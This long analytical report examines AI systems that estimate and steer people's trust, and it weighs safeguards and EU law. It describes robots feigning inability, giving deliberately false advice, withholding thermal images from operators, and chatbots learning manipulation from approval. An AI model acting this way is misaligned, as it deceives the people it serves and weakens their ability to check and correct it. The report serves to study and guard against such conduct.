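| Counter-explanation for a doctor who trusts an assistant too much | Designers intend more careful thought; the software follows a fixed rule | That a high trust rating triggered it | More accurate decisions on average | Partly, if the doctor can judge the reasons |
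| Thermal images withheld to save time | The controller has both | Why the images are missing | Quicker answers, but less chance to spot bad advice | Less than it would with the images |
| False "thinking" message | Designers intend more trust; the software follows a fixed rule | That no extra reasoning takes place | A 10-second wait and no real benefit | No |
| Robot that feigns inability to carry plates | The planner has both | That the robot could easily carry more | More work and a lower score | No |
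| Robot that gives false advice to a distrustful person | The planner has both | That the advice contradicts the robot's own estimate | A better expected result now | Not for its sensors; yes for its honesty |

The "thinking" message and the feigned inability are the easiest to condemn because both mislead people and neither helps them. Susser and colleagues hold that an attempt counts as manipulation only if it succeeds. The message had no real effect, so they would probably call it a manipulative practice, meaning a strategy one would expect to manipulate people.

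False advice is the hardest case because, in the simulation, it improves the expected result for the person it deceives. The benefit lasts only as long as that person keeps doing the opposite of what the robot recommends. Guo and colleagues warn that such behaviour could eventually lead people to stop using the robot. People would also be right to consider the robot dishonest and distrust its advice, although its sensors deserve more trust than they get.

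The counter-explanation and the missing images are less clear cases. The doctor can read the counter-explanation and reject it, which makes it close to ordinary persuasion. However, GPT-4o wrote these explanations on request for right and wrong answers alike, so the doctor could judge whether the assistant had made a mistake only from the quality of the reasons, not from the fact that an explanation appeared. Withholding the images removes the doctor's means of judging a particular recommendation, although a designer might reasonably leave them out for everyone if they took too long to read.

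### No display is neutral

Defenders of steering can point out that even the plainest display affects trust, so a designer who ignores trust still influences it without knowing how. Carroll and colleagues agree that almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them.

But choosing a display for its effect on trust is still different from choosing it for the information it gives. Operators can learn what a fixed display leaves out and allow for it, but an adaptive display's omissions depend on an estimate they cannot see. Designers are also at fault if they ignore a known effect on trust. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of it if they are reckless about how they achieve an aim. Because no display is neutral, designers have good reason to measure effects on trust, but this doesn't justify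 hiding what they do about those effects.

A stronger argument is that, without help, people often trust automation too much or too little. Highly trusting doctors accepted about a quarter of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, and those mistakes would harm patients if the assistant did nothing. Giving people better evidence and leaving their attitudes alone is not always enough. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, a reliability indicator did little to stop people relying on the automatic inspection during a storm, but a written message questioning their choice helped. That message openly tried to change their minds, so the result supports intervening but not hiding the intervention.

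### Deception for the user's benefit

Some designers defend concealment too. Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) argue in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* that researchers have concentrated on eliminating malicious deception and overlooked deception that benefits the user as well as the developer. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* reports examples from Adar's collection. Early electronic telephone exchanges sometimes misdirected a call, and engineers let it connect to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again. Researchers have also experimented with rehabilitation robots that under-report how hard a patient is pushing, to help the patient get past a feeling of weakness.

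There is some evidence that deception can help. Shim and Arkin (2016) defend "other-oriented" robot deception and report a benefit in a study with elderly people. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a robot arm that passes dirty utensils to a person washing up. The arm can deliberately fumble harmless items, such as a spatula, so that someone who trusts it too much will not rely on it to pass a knife.

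The knife example supports steering better than the others, because the deception leads people to a safe conclusion. But the evidence for that conclusion is fake, and people may also conclude that the robot is bad with spatulas. The robot could instead tell them not to let it pass the knife, and the paper suggests studying verbal communication as an alternative.

University of Waterloo's *Is honesty always the best policy in design?* describes the opposing view of the industrial designer Dieter Rams, who thought dishonesty was a shortcut for getting users to accept a product without the hard work of designing it well. For example, according to Michigan IT's *Just wait…trust me* (2017), the tax software TurboTax tries to build users' confidence with a preset progress bar that makes it appear to be working through their tax information. By Jacovi and colleagues' proposed test, this confidence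 is unwarranted even if every calculation is correct, because the bar would look the same if the calculations were wrong.

Deceptions about the machine's reliability seem harder to defend than the others. The rehabilitation robot misleads patients about their strength, which might help them recover. The telephone exchange misled callers about how often it failed, which did little harm because the worst outcome was a wrong number. But an operator who must decide when to check a machine needs to know how often it makes mistakes.

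### When the system controls its own check

Operators are useful partly because they can catch errors the system misses. If the system also controls how much they trust it, that check depends on the system being checked. Operators who rely on the system's sensors and displays are never fully independent of it, but steering their trust makes them more dependent.

In this invented example, decisions improve on average even though the operator catches fewer of the system's errors. Of the system's 100 recommendations, 90 are right. Without intervention, the operator rejects half of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The software then starts raising the operator's trust whenever its confidence is high, after which the operator rejects only 10% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones. Its confidence is high for 80 of the 90 right recommendations and for some of the wrong ones.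 The last column weights accepting a wrong recommendation ten times as heavily as rejecting a right one.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total mistakes | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator left alone | 5 | 18 | 23 | 68 |
| Steering, software confident about 8 of its 10 errors | 8.2 | 6 | 14.2 | 88 |
| Steering, software confident about 2 of its 10 errors | 5.8 | 6 | 11.8 | 64 |

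Steering reduces the number of mistakes in both cases. When the software's estimate of its own reliability is too high, however, the operator misses more of its errors, and if those errors are serious, the operator would have done better without the steering. A study that measured only the accuracy of decisions would not detect this.

Something similar happened with a real chatbot built by Ding and colleagues. Its starting score for its own trustworthiness was so high that it immediately classed every user as under-trusting. The users' caution may have been sensible, but the software treated it as a fault to correct.

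One experiment counts at least partly against the argument. Srinivasan and Thomason tested an overconfident assistant that was right slightly less often than people working alone (64% against 67%). Each question had only two options, so whenever the assistant and a person disagreed, one of them was right. If their mistakes were unrelated, the assistant would have been right in about 47% of disagreements, and persuading sceptics to follow it every time would have made their decisions slightly worse. Yet showing explanations to people with low trust improved their accuracy, and the gains were largest with this assistant. The explanations probably helped people judge the answers for themselves, which an intervention that raised trust without giving them anything to judge would not do.

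Steering can also strengthen the operator's check on the software, since lowering an operator's trust may prompt them to look more closely. This too depends on the software detecting when it is likely to be wrong. If it casts doubt on too many good recommendations, operators may learn to ignore its warnings.

### What consent would require

Carroll and colleagues argue that people can consent to being influenced, but not to influence they don't know about. For example, someone might ask a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. An operator could agree to a display that becomes simpler when they are under pressure, or to a warning when they seem to be relying on the system too much. Srinivasan and Thomason encourage developers to tell users that an assistant is modelling their trust.

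It is less clear how much detail people need. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people need only be able to rely on reasonable assumptions, and most smokers can guess why the pictures are there. The influence would have been hidden if it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers. Similarly, an operator who sees no thermal images might assume that the robot has none. A general notice that the display adapts would not correct this assumption, but a label marking the images as available would.

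Whether the steering could still work after disclosure is also a rough test of the steering itself. Counter-explanations could still work if doctors knew why they appeared, because the reasons they give would be the same. The "thinking" message and the feigned inability could not, because both depend on people believing something false.

Consent is weaker at work, where refusing may mean losing one's job. Susser and colleagues call the maps of passenger demand that Uber showed its drivers manipulative, because the maps mixed current demand with predictions. They don't raise the same objection to queuing up the next ride before the current one ends, because drivers can see what is happening, but they add that there may be other reasons to question it. A soldier who is ordered to use a display that they know adapts to their trust is in a similar position, because knowing about the influence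 doesn't make it voluntary.

### Responsibility after an accident

Suppose the robot recommends light armour and the controller leaves out the thermal images, one of which shows a gunman. The operator accepts the recommendation and someone is injured. The records would show that a human made the decision, but not that the human lacked evidence the system had.

Carroll and colleagues say that describing a system as having intent does not excuse its designers, who remain responsible for making it safe even when it behaves unpredictably. In this accident, the designers would be responsible for the rule that left out the image. Whether the operator is also to blame depends largely on what they could have known. They might share the blame if they knew they could request images and had time to look, but it would be unfair to blame them for not checking if the controller had removed that option.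 People may blame them anyway. Susser and colleagues observe that many people think coercion almost always excuses someone's actions but manipulation only sometimes does.

The designers could reply that every instrument panel leaves something out, and that showing all the images might cause more injuries through delay. This defence is reasonable if they tested the claim and told operators about the omission. It is weaker if the software left out the image because of its effect on trust, since the operator's doubts might have prevented the injury.

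Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company developing an assistant for clinicians may worry more about over-reliance than under-reliance, because it could be liable for the results. They suggest a scoring function that weighs the two against each other. If the company set those weights according to its own legal exposure, the assistant might discourage doctors from accepting good advice, which would harm patients.

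### Losing skill and vigilance

Steering that saves effort now may leave operators less able to check the system later. When the armour controller weights search time and answering time equally, it never shows the thermal images, so operators get no practice reading them. If the robot's recommendations then became unreliable, showing operators the images might not help them much.

There is little direct evidence that this happens. The experiments on trust controllers lasted a few missions of 15 buildings, or 30 questions, which is too short to observe a gradual loss of skill. Losey and Sadigh suggest that misleading behaviour could have the opposite effect, because an assistive robot that seems to need help may keep its user involved. But in their pole-balancing experiment the extra involvement came with worse performance, and NASA's engagement system kept operators involved without misleading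 them.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar concern about assistants that people use throughout their lives. It argues that relationships with these assistants should preserve autonomy and not rest on material dependence. Rewarding a controller for the speed or accuracy of today's decisions gives it no incentive to preserve a skill that the operator may need next year.

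### Decisions without a right answer

To judge whether trust is well placed, we need a way to tell whether the system was right. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that many decisions don't offer one. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance may not have been what mattered.

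According to Benk and Sokol, calibrating trust requires a known right answer, a stable benchmark and a fixed understanding of the problem. These exist in what decision theorists call small worlds, where the possible situations and their consequences are known. The armour task is a small world because gunmen are either present or absent and every outcome is measured in seconds. In a large world, people may not know all the options or even what they want. The hiker could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced. A system built only to manage whether the hiker trusts its recommendation would never suggest these options.

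A stable benchmark is needed but especially hard to get with steering, because a system that changes its user's beliefs, preferences or goals also changes the standard by which the user judges its advice.

Benk and Sokol discuss two objections to their view. The first is that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury, even though Benk and Sokol would judge it by how well the hiker structured the problem and chose a strategy. The second comes from researchers who think trust calibration only needs better mathematics and have based it on statistical decision theory. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only when the goals and possible outcomes are already settled. They argue that researchers apply calibration to problems it doesn't suit, not that trust is irrelevant.

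Their argument still allows for calibrating trust, because large decisions often contain smaller questions that have answers. The hiker still benefits from knowing how far to trust the tool about distance, and a doctor from knowing how far to trust an assistant's reading of a scan. But the argument weakens the case for steering trust wherever nobody can establish that decisions have improved. Whether a frail patient should have an operation depends partly on what the patient values, and no later test will show which choice was correct. A controller would have to maximise something easier to measure, such as speed, agreement or satisfaction, and the doctor's doubts might be the only sign that it was maximising the wrong thing.

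## What safeguards can designers and the law impose?

Designers can limit the information a trust controller may withhold from operators, let operators see and correct its estimate of them, and stop rewarding it for changing their trust. European Union law already bans some harmful manipulation, but most of its transparency and human oversight requirements do not take effect until December 2027 or later.

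### A guaranteed minimum of true information

One safeguard is to limit the controller's choices. Designers set the minimum information that every operator must see. The controller may add accurate information, but may not remove any of the minimum or show anything false. In the armour task, the minimum might be the recommendation, the sensor bar and a label saying that thermal images are available. The controller would then decide only whether to display the images. The rule would also forbid the false "thinking" message and the false advice to distrustful people. This safeguard works even if the controller's model of the person is wrong, because it restricts what the system shows regardless of how people react.

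Accurate information can still mislead if the controller chooses which information to show. Suppose the controller could show one of the seven thermal images and always picked one with no gunman in it. The image would be genuine, but the operator would see an empty room even when a gunman was hiding in the building. A stricter rule would let the controller choose how much evidence to show but not which parts, and require it to decide before it has any data on what the images contain.

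A higher minimum leaves less room to adapt. If it includes the images, the armour controller cannot adapt at all. The published experiments do not show which minimum strikes the best balance, because that controller could always show the recommendation alone.

### Evidence on request

A button that reveals all the system's evidence would keep the display simple without withholding information. But operators have to suspect they need the button, and those who trust the system too much are the least likely to press it. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, most people did not act even on a reliability figure that was always visible.

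Some people may not find the button. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that some users of chatbots that remember past conversations did not know they could manage those memories. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) suggests that regulators stop developers from burying such controls in a settings menu, for instance with rules on how many clicks it takes to reach them.

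A request also gives the controller evidence about the operator's trust. If the controller counts each request as distrust, it may change its display to regain that trust, and operators who check carefully will see different displays from those who don't. Designers can prevent this by leaving requests out of the trust estimate. The estimate would be slightly less accurate, but operators could check the system without changing how it treats them.

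### Letting people see and correct the estimate

A trust controller already holds its estimate as a number, so displaying it is easy. It is harder to display a chatbot's picture of its user, which is spread across the network's internal activity. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a prototype called TalkTuner that does this for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They generated thousands of artificial conversations with users of known characteristics, and recorded the activity inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, for each category:

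probability that the user belongs to the category = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here *x* is a list of 5,120 numbers describing the network's activity, and θ is the list of weights the probe learns. On artificial conversations held out for testing, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time.

Users can also change the picture. When someone sets their gender to male, the software adds a multiple of a similar list of weights to the network's activity, which pushes it towards the pattern for male users. Such changes affect the chatbot's answers. It had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

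Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six exchanges, the dashboard showed 78% of their characteristics correctly, not counting socioeconomic status, which the researchers did not ask about. Across all exchanges, it was accurate more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Participants strongly wanted to see the dashboard and use its controls, though five found it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy.

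Users also found biases that the researchers had not expected. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary, set his status to low, and got a plan for eight days. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and trusted the chatbot less as a result. This is a good argument for disclosure, because users may test things a developer has not thought of.

Disclosure can also raise trust for poor reasons. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly, but a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give wrong information about flights. *Neural Transparency* (2025) also reports that displaying a chatbot's predicted personality traits increased trust. Designers therefore need to test how a dashboard affects trust, as they would with any other display.

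### What a correction would do

Operators should be able to correct only the controller's estimate of their trust, because they know their own trust better than the software does, but not necessarily how reliable the robot is. The armour controller would benefit from such corrections, because a single refusal can cut its estimated chance of high trust to 13%. As an invented example, suppose the operator could then press a button marked "I still trust the robot", which 80% of people with high trust and 10% of people with low trust would press. After a press, the new weights are 0.13 × 0.8 = 0.104 for high trust and 0.87 × 0.1 = 0.087 for low trust, so the estimated chance of high trust recovers to about 54%.

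People seem to accept many inferences about themselves, but not all. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that the researchers' software had drawn from their chat histories. Comfort averaged about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 users were uncomfortable with at least one inference. For inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, comfort averaged 1.74. One participant complained that the software had treated a single request as a habit, which resembles the armour controller's mistake. Another minded personalised adverts less than a system that silently changed how it talked to them.

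Participants in a study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to correct false inferences about themselves and to restrict who could use true ones. They were less comfortable with advertisers having the inferences (2.58) than with the company running the chatbot having them (3.75). The researchers did not ask about employers, but operators might well accept a controller using an estimate of their trust and still object to their manager seeing it.

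A correction also has to last. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a user of a companion chatbot reported that it accepted a correction immediately but "later it would forget again". Designers could avoid this problem by not inferring preferences. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compares a slider that users set with software that adjusts in the background based on the conversation's tone. An operator could choose a level of detail in the same way, although someone who trusts the robot too much might choose too little.

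Later dashboards have mostly shown the chatbot's traits instead of its picture of the user. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists three dashboard-like interfaces for ordinary users, and only TalkTuner shows information about the user. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested displays of the chatbot's traits on 246 people. One group saw no display, one saw a fixed display of traits such as empathy and sycophancy, and one saw a display that changed after every message.

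After a ten-minute chat, people who saw a fixed or updating display of the chatbot's traits rated those traits more accurately than people who saw no display, by a modest 0.36 standard deviations. People with the updating display were more accurate than those with the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations. Only people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot. However, the researchers judged accuracy against the same internal scores they used to make the displays, so the result partly reflects how well people remembered what they had seen. One user noticed that the fixed display had gone out of date. It rated the chatbot as slightly empathetic, but the user found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and by then the internal scores matched the user's view.

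### A record of what the system withheld

A log can help investigators and auditors afterwards, though it cannot help the operator at the moment of decision. For each building, the armour controller could record its estimates, the displays it chose and rejected, and the predicted value of each display. After an injury, investigators might learn from the log that the robot had an image of the gunman and that the controller left it out to save a predicted 0.4 seconds. Auditors could also search many missions for patterns, such as the controller omitting evidence more often when the robot is wrong.

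A chatbot has no such table of values to record. Asking it for its reasons is a poor substitute because language models are unreliable at explaining their own output, as Chen, Wu and colleagues point out. A developer can still record the user's messages, any trust estimate, and the model's instructions and version, so that others can repeat the conversation with a different estimate and see what changes.

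The log also records which employees distrust their equipment. If managers can read it, operators may accept advice they doubt in order to look cooperative. That would make their decisions worse and the trust estimate less accurate, so designers should restrict access to cases such as accident investigations.

### Scoring the controller as if trust had not changed

Designers can also change the controller's reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea of scoring a recommender by users' original opinions. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to harm through deliberate influence, and they give political beliefs as an example. To protect trust in this way, a designer would:

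1. Choose a default, such as always showing the recommendation and the sensor bar.
2. Predict how the operator's trust would develop under that default.
3. Score each possible display as if trust developed that way, while letting everything else respond to the display.

The controller can still affect trust, but it gains nothing by doing so. In an example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent gets 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path and 1 point by a long one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it will use the short path.

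They also tried the method in the simulated recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used. It slowed but did not stop the change in users' interests, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations changed the simulated users' interests, because they came to like whatever they saw. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are also harmless, which is hard to prove.

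The method is also difficult to apply beyond a single step, because designers cannot determine the effects it requires from experiments alone and have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

### Penalising unusual changes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, leave the incentive to shift users' preferences in place but add a penalty. They first use records of past behaviour to train a model that predicts how people's preferences would change under a new recommender. They then choose some changes to treat as safe, and score each recommendation by the user's current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if recommendations were random. A recommender that makes people like something they would otherwise have disliked scores well on the first measure and badly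 on the other two.

In a simulation, the table shows the effect on a recommender that planned ahead:

| How the researchers valued the recommendations | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked as intended, but it lowered the first score by about 30%, which a company might not accept. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also designed the simulation so that the recommender would gain from changing users' preferences. When the recommender learned from their predictive model instead of the simulated users, the penalty still worked nearly as well. The predictive model overestimated how well the recommender would do without a penalty, but it correctly ranked the recommenders with and without one.

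### The two limits in the armour task

An invented example shows what each method would change. The robot recommends light armour, and the controller can add the thermal images or a false warning that the robot has a fault. The images lower the chance of high trust from 95% to 80%, and the false warning lowers it to 30%. The figures are seconds saved compared with showing the recommendation alone:

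| | Thermal images | False warning |
|---|---|---|
| Better evidence about this building | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lower trust in the robot | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Slower answers | −0.7 | 0 |
| **Ordinary score** | **1.1** | **1.3** |
| Path-specific score, with no credit for lower trust | 0.8 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 0.04 seconds per point of trust | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| Score with a penalty of 0.1 seconds per point of trust | −0.4 | −5.2 |

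The ordinary controller chooses the false warning. The path-specific controller and the one with the small penalty choose the images. The controller with the larger penalty shows neither, because the penalty rules out even a well-founded loss of trust.

The first row is essential. The real armour controller's reward leaves out the value of better evidence, so its path-specific score for the images would be −0.7 and it would never show them. A safeguard against influence can therefore leave people less informed if the reward does not count the benefit of better information.

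Removing all influence on trust would also remove legitimate calibration. Suppose the robot's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. A controller that must keep trust at its original level would incur a penalty for revealing the failures. A system with no reward for changing trust might never send a warning like the written message in the drone experiment. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues likewise warn against a system that actively keeps preferences from changing. For trust, a better baseline might be the level operators would reach if they saw all the evidence and had time to study it. The penalty would then apply to displays that move trust away from that informed level.

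Neither method guarantees honesty. In the protective gear simulation, giving distrustful people false advice raises the system's score immediately, even if their trust never changes. A path-specific score would not prevent this, just as the agent still takes the short path once the person is in the river. Designers would also need the rule against false information.

### What the EU ban on manipulation requires

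The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and authorities must assess each case individually.

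The harm condition excludes much of what philosophers would call manipulation. The false "thinking" message was deceptive, but it only made people wait for 10 seconds. A companion app that keeps someone chatting for another minute and a half probably does too little harm on any one occasion to meet the condition. False safety advice is more likely to qualify, because someone who follows it could be injured.

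The European Commission published guidelines explaining the bans on 4 February 2025, but the guidelines are not legally binding (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The news site ThePrint reports that the banned practices include AI-driven designs that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments.

The Act is less clear about systems that learn to manipulate on their own, like the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on approval. It covers harmful effects as well as aims, and according to its preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. But a company could argue that behaviour it never designed was not "purposefully" manipulative. A separate ban protects people from systems that exploit their age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it does not list gullibility.

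The Act also excludes systems for exclusively military use, so an army could use the armour controller without following any of these rules.

### Does the ban on inferring emotions cover trust?

The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble describes these systems as potentially unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act Spotlight on Emotional Recognition Systems in the Workplace*, 2025).

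Whether the ban covers a trust estimate depends first on the data used to make it. The guidelines limit the ban to biometric data, and the law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises them as allowing systems that infer emotions in other ways. Scalp recordings and skin conductance are almost certainly biometric, but a record of which recommendations someone accepted is not biometric in any ordinary sense.

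Response times are harder to classify. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the guidelines count keystroke patterns as biometric data. Using the rhythm of someone's clicks to detect anxiety would be similar. The armour controller only checks whether each answer was fast or slow, and uses this to estimate workload. That probably puts it outside the ban, though the guidelines don't bind courts.

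Whether the ban applies also depends on whether trust counts as an emotion. The Act's preamble lists examples such as happiness, anger and shame but not trust, which researchers usually define as an attitude. A system could instead infer that a worker intends to reject the next recommendation. Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to intentions, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says that intentions seem to fall outside it.

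A controller that reads skin conductance might qualify for the safety exception if its purpose is to prevent injuries, but it would not if its purpose is to save time. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes the exceptions as limited. Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover still counts as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

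The emotion rule therefore depends more on how a system makes its estimate than on how the estimate is used. The rule may ban a controller that analyzes workers' faces and offers anxious workers more explanation, but may not cover one that uses clicks and hides evidence.

Data-protection law covers more of these estimates. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a trust estimate linked to an identifiable operator is personal data, and the operator can ask to see it. Correcting it is more complicated, because it is unclear when a probability is inaccurate. California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's attitudes, which seem to include trust.

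### Drowsy and distracted drivers

EU vehicle rules require some driver monitoring. The General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires all new vehicles to have systems that warn drowsy drivers from July 2024 and distracted drivers from July 2026. The AI Act's emotion ban does not conflict with this, even for a lorry driver at work, because the Act's preamble treats fatigue as a physical state and mentions detecting it in drivers and pilots to prevent accidents.

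Like trust controllers, these systems respond to an estimate of the driver's state, but they warn the driver openly, and the detailed rules set thresholds that anyone can look up. At 50 km/h or more, for example, the distraction system must respond when the driver has looked away from the road for about 3.5 seconds. By contrast, a driver using the experimental car display by Akash and colleagues would not know why it had stopped marking pedestrians.

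Under the vehicle rules, carmakers must also keep data about the driver within the system, withhold it from third parties and delete it immediately after processing. This protects drivers from surveillance, but it would also prevent investigators from using the data after a crash. Designers of trust controllers need to balance these aims, perhaps by keeping a record of what the controller displayed but not the raw measurements of the person.

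### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

The AI Act's most relevant duties apply to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The Act also requires automatic logs and clear instructions.

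These duties have not yet started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Starts |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, or that a system is reading their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
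| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

Systems on the market before the high-risk duties start must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, adds that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk and on the duties to inform people.

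The duties will leave gaps even when they apply. People can be told that they are using AI without being told that it is estimating their trust, and the specific notice about emotion recognition covers only biometric data. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, so a hospital might learn that a display adapts without its doctors learning this. The logging duty does not expressly require a record of the evidence the system withheld.

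A trust controller that gives counter-explanations to people who trust a system too much might help a provider comply with the duty on automation bias, while one that raises trust to speed up decisions would work against that duty. But the law requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not change what they do.

Some trust controllers may not count as high-risk. The 2026 regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, and its preamble excludes software that a provider intends only for user assistance or performance optimisation. A company could describe an adaptive display that way, but it would then find it hard to advertise the display as preventing injuries. The regulation also removes machinery, including many industrial robots, from the products that the AI Act's high-risk duties cover directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements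 to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
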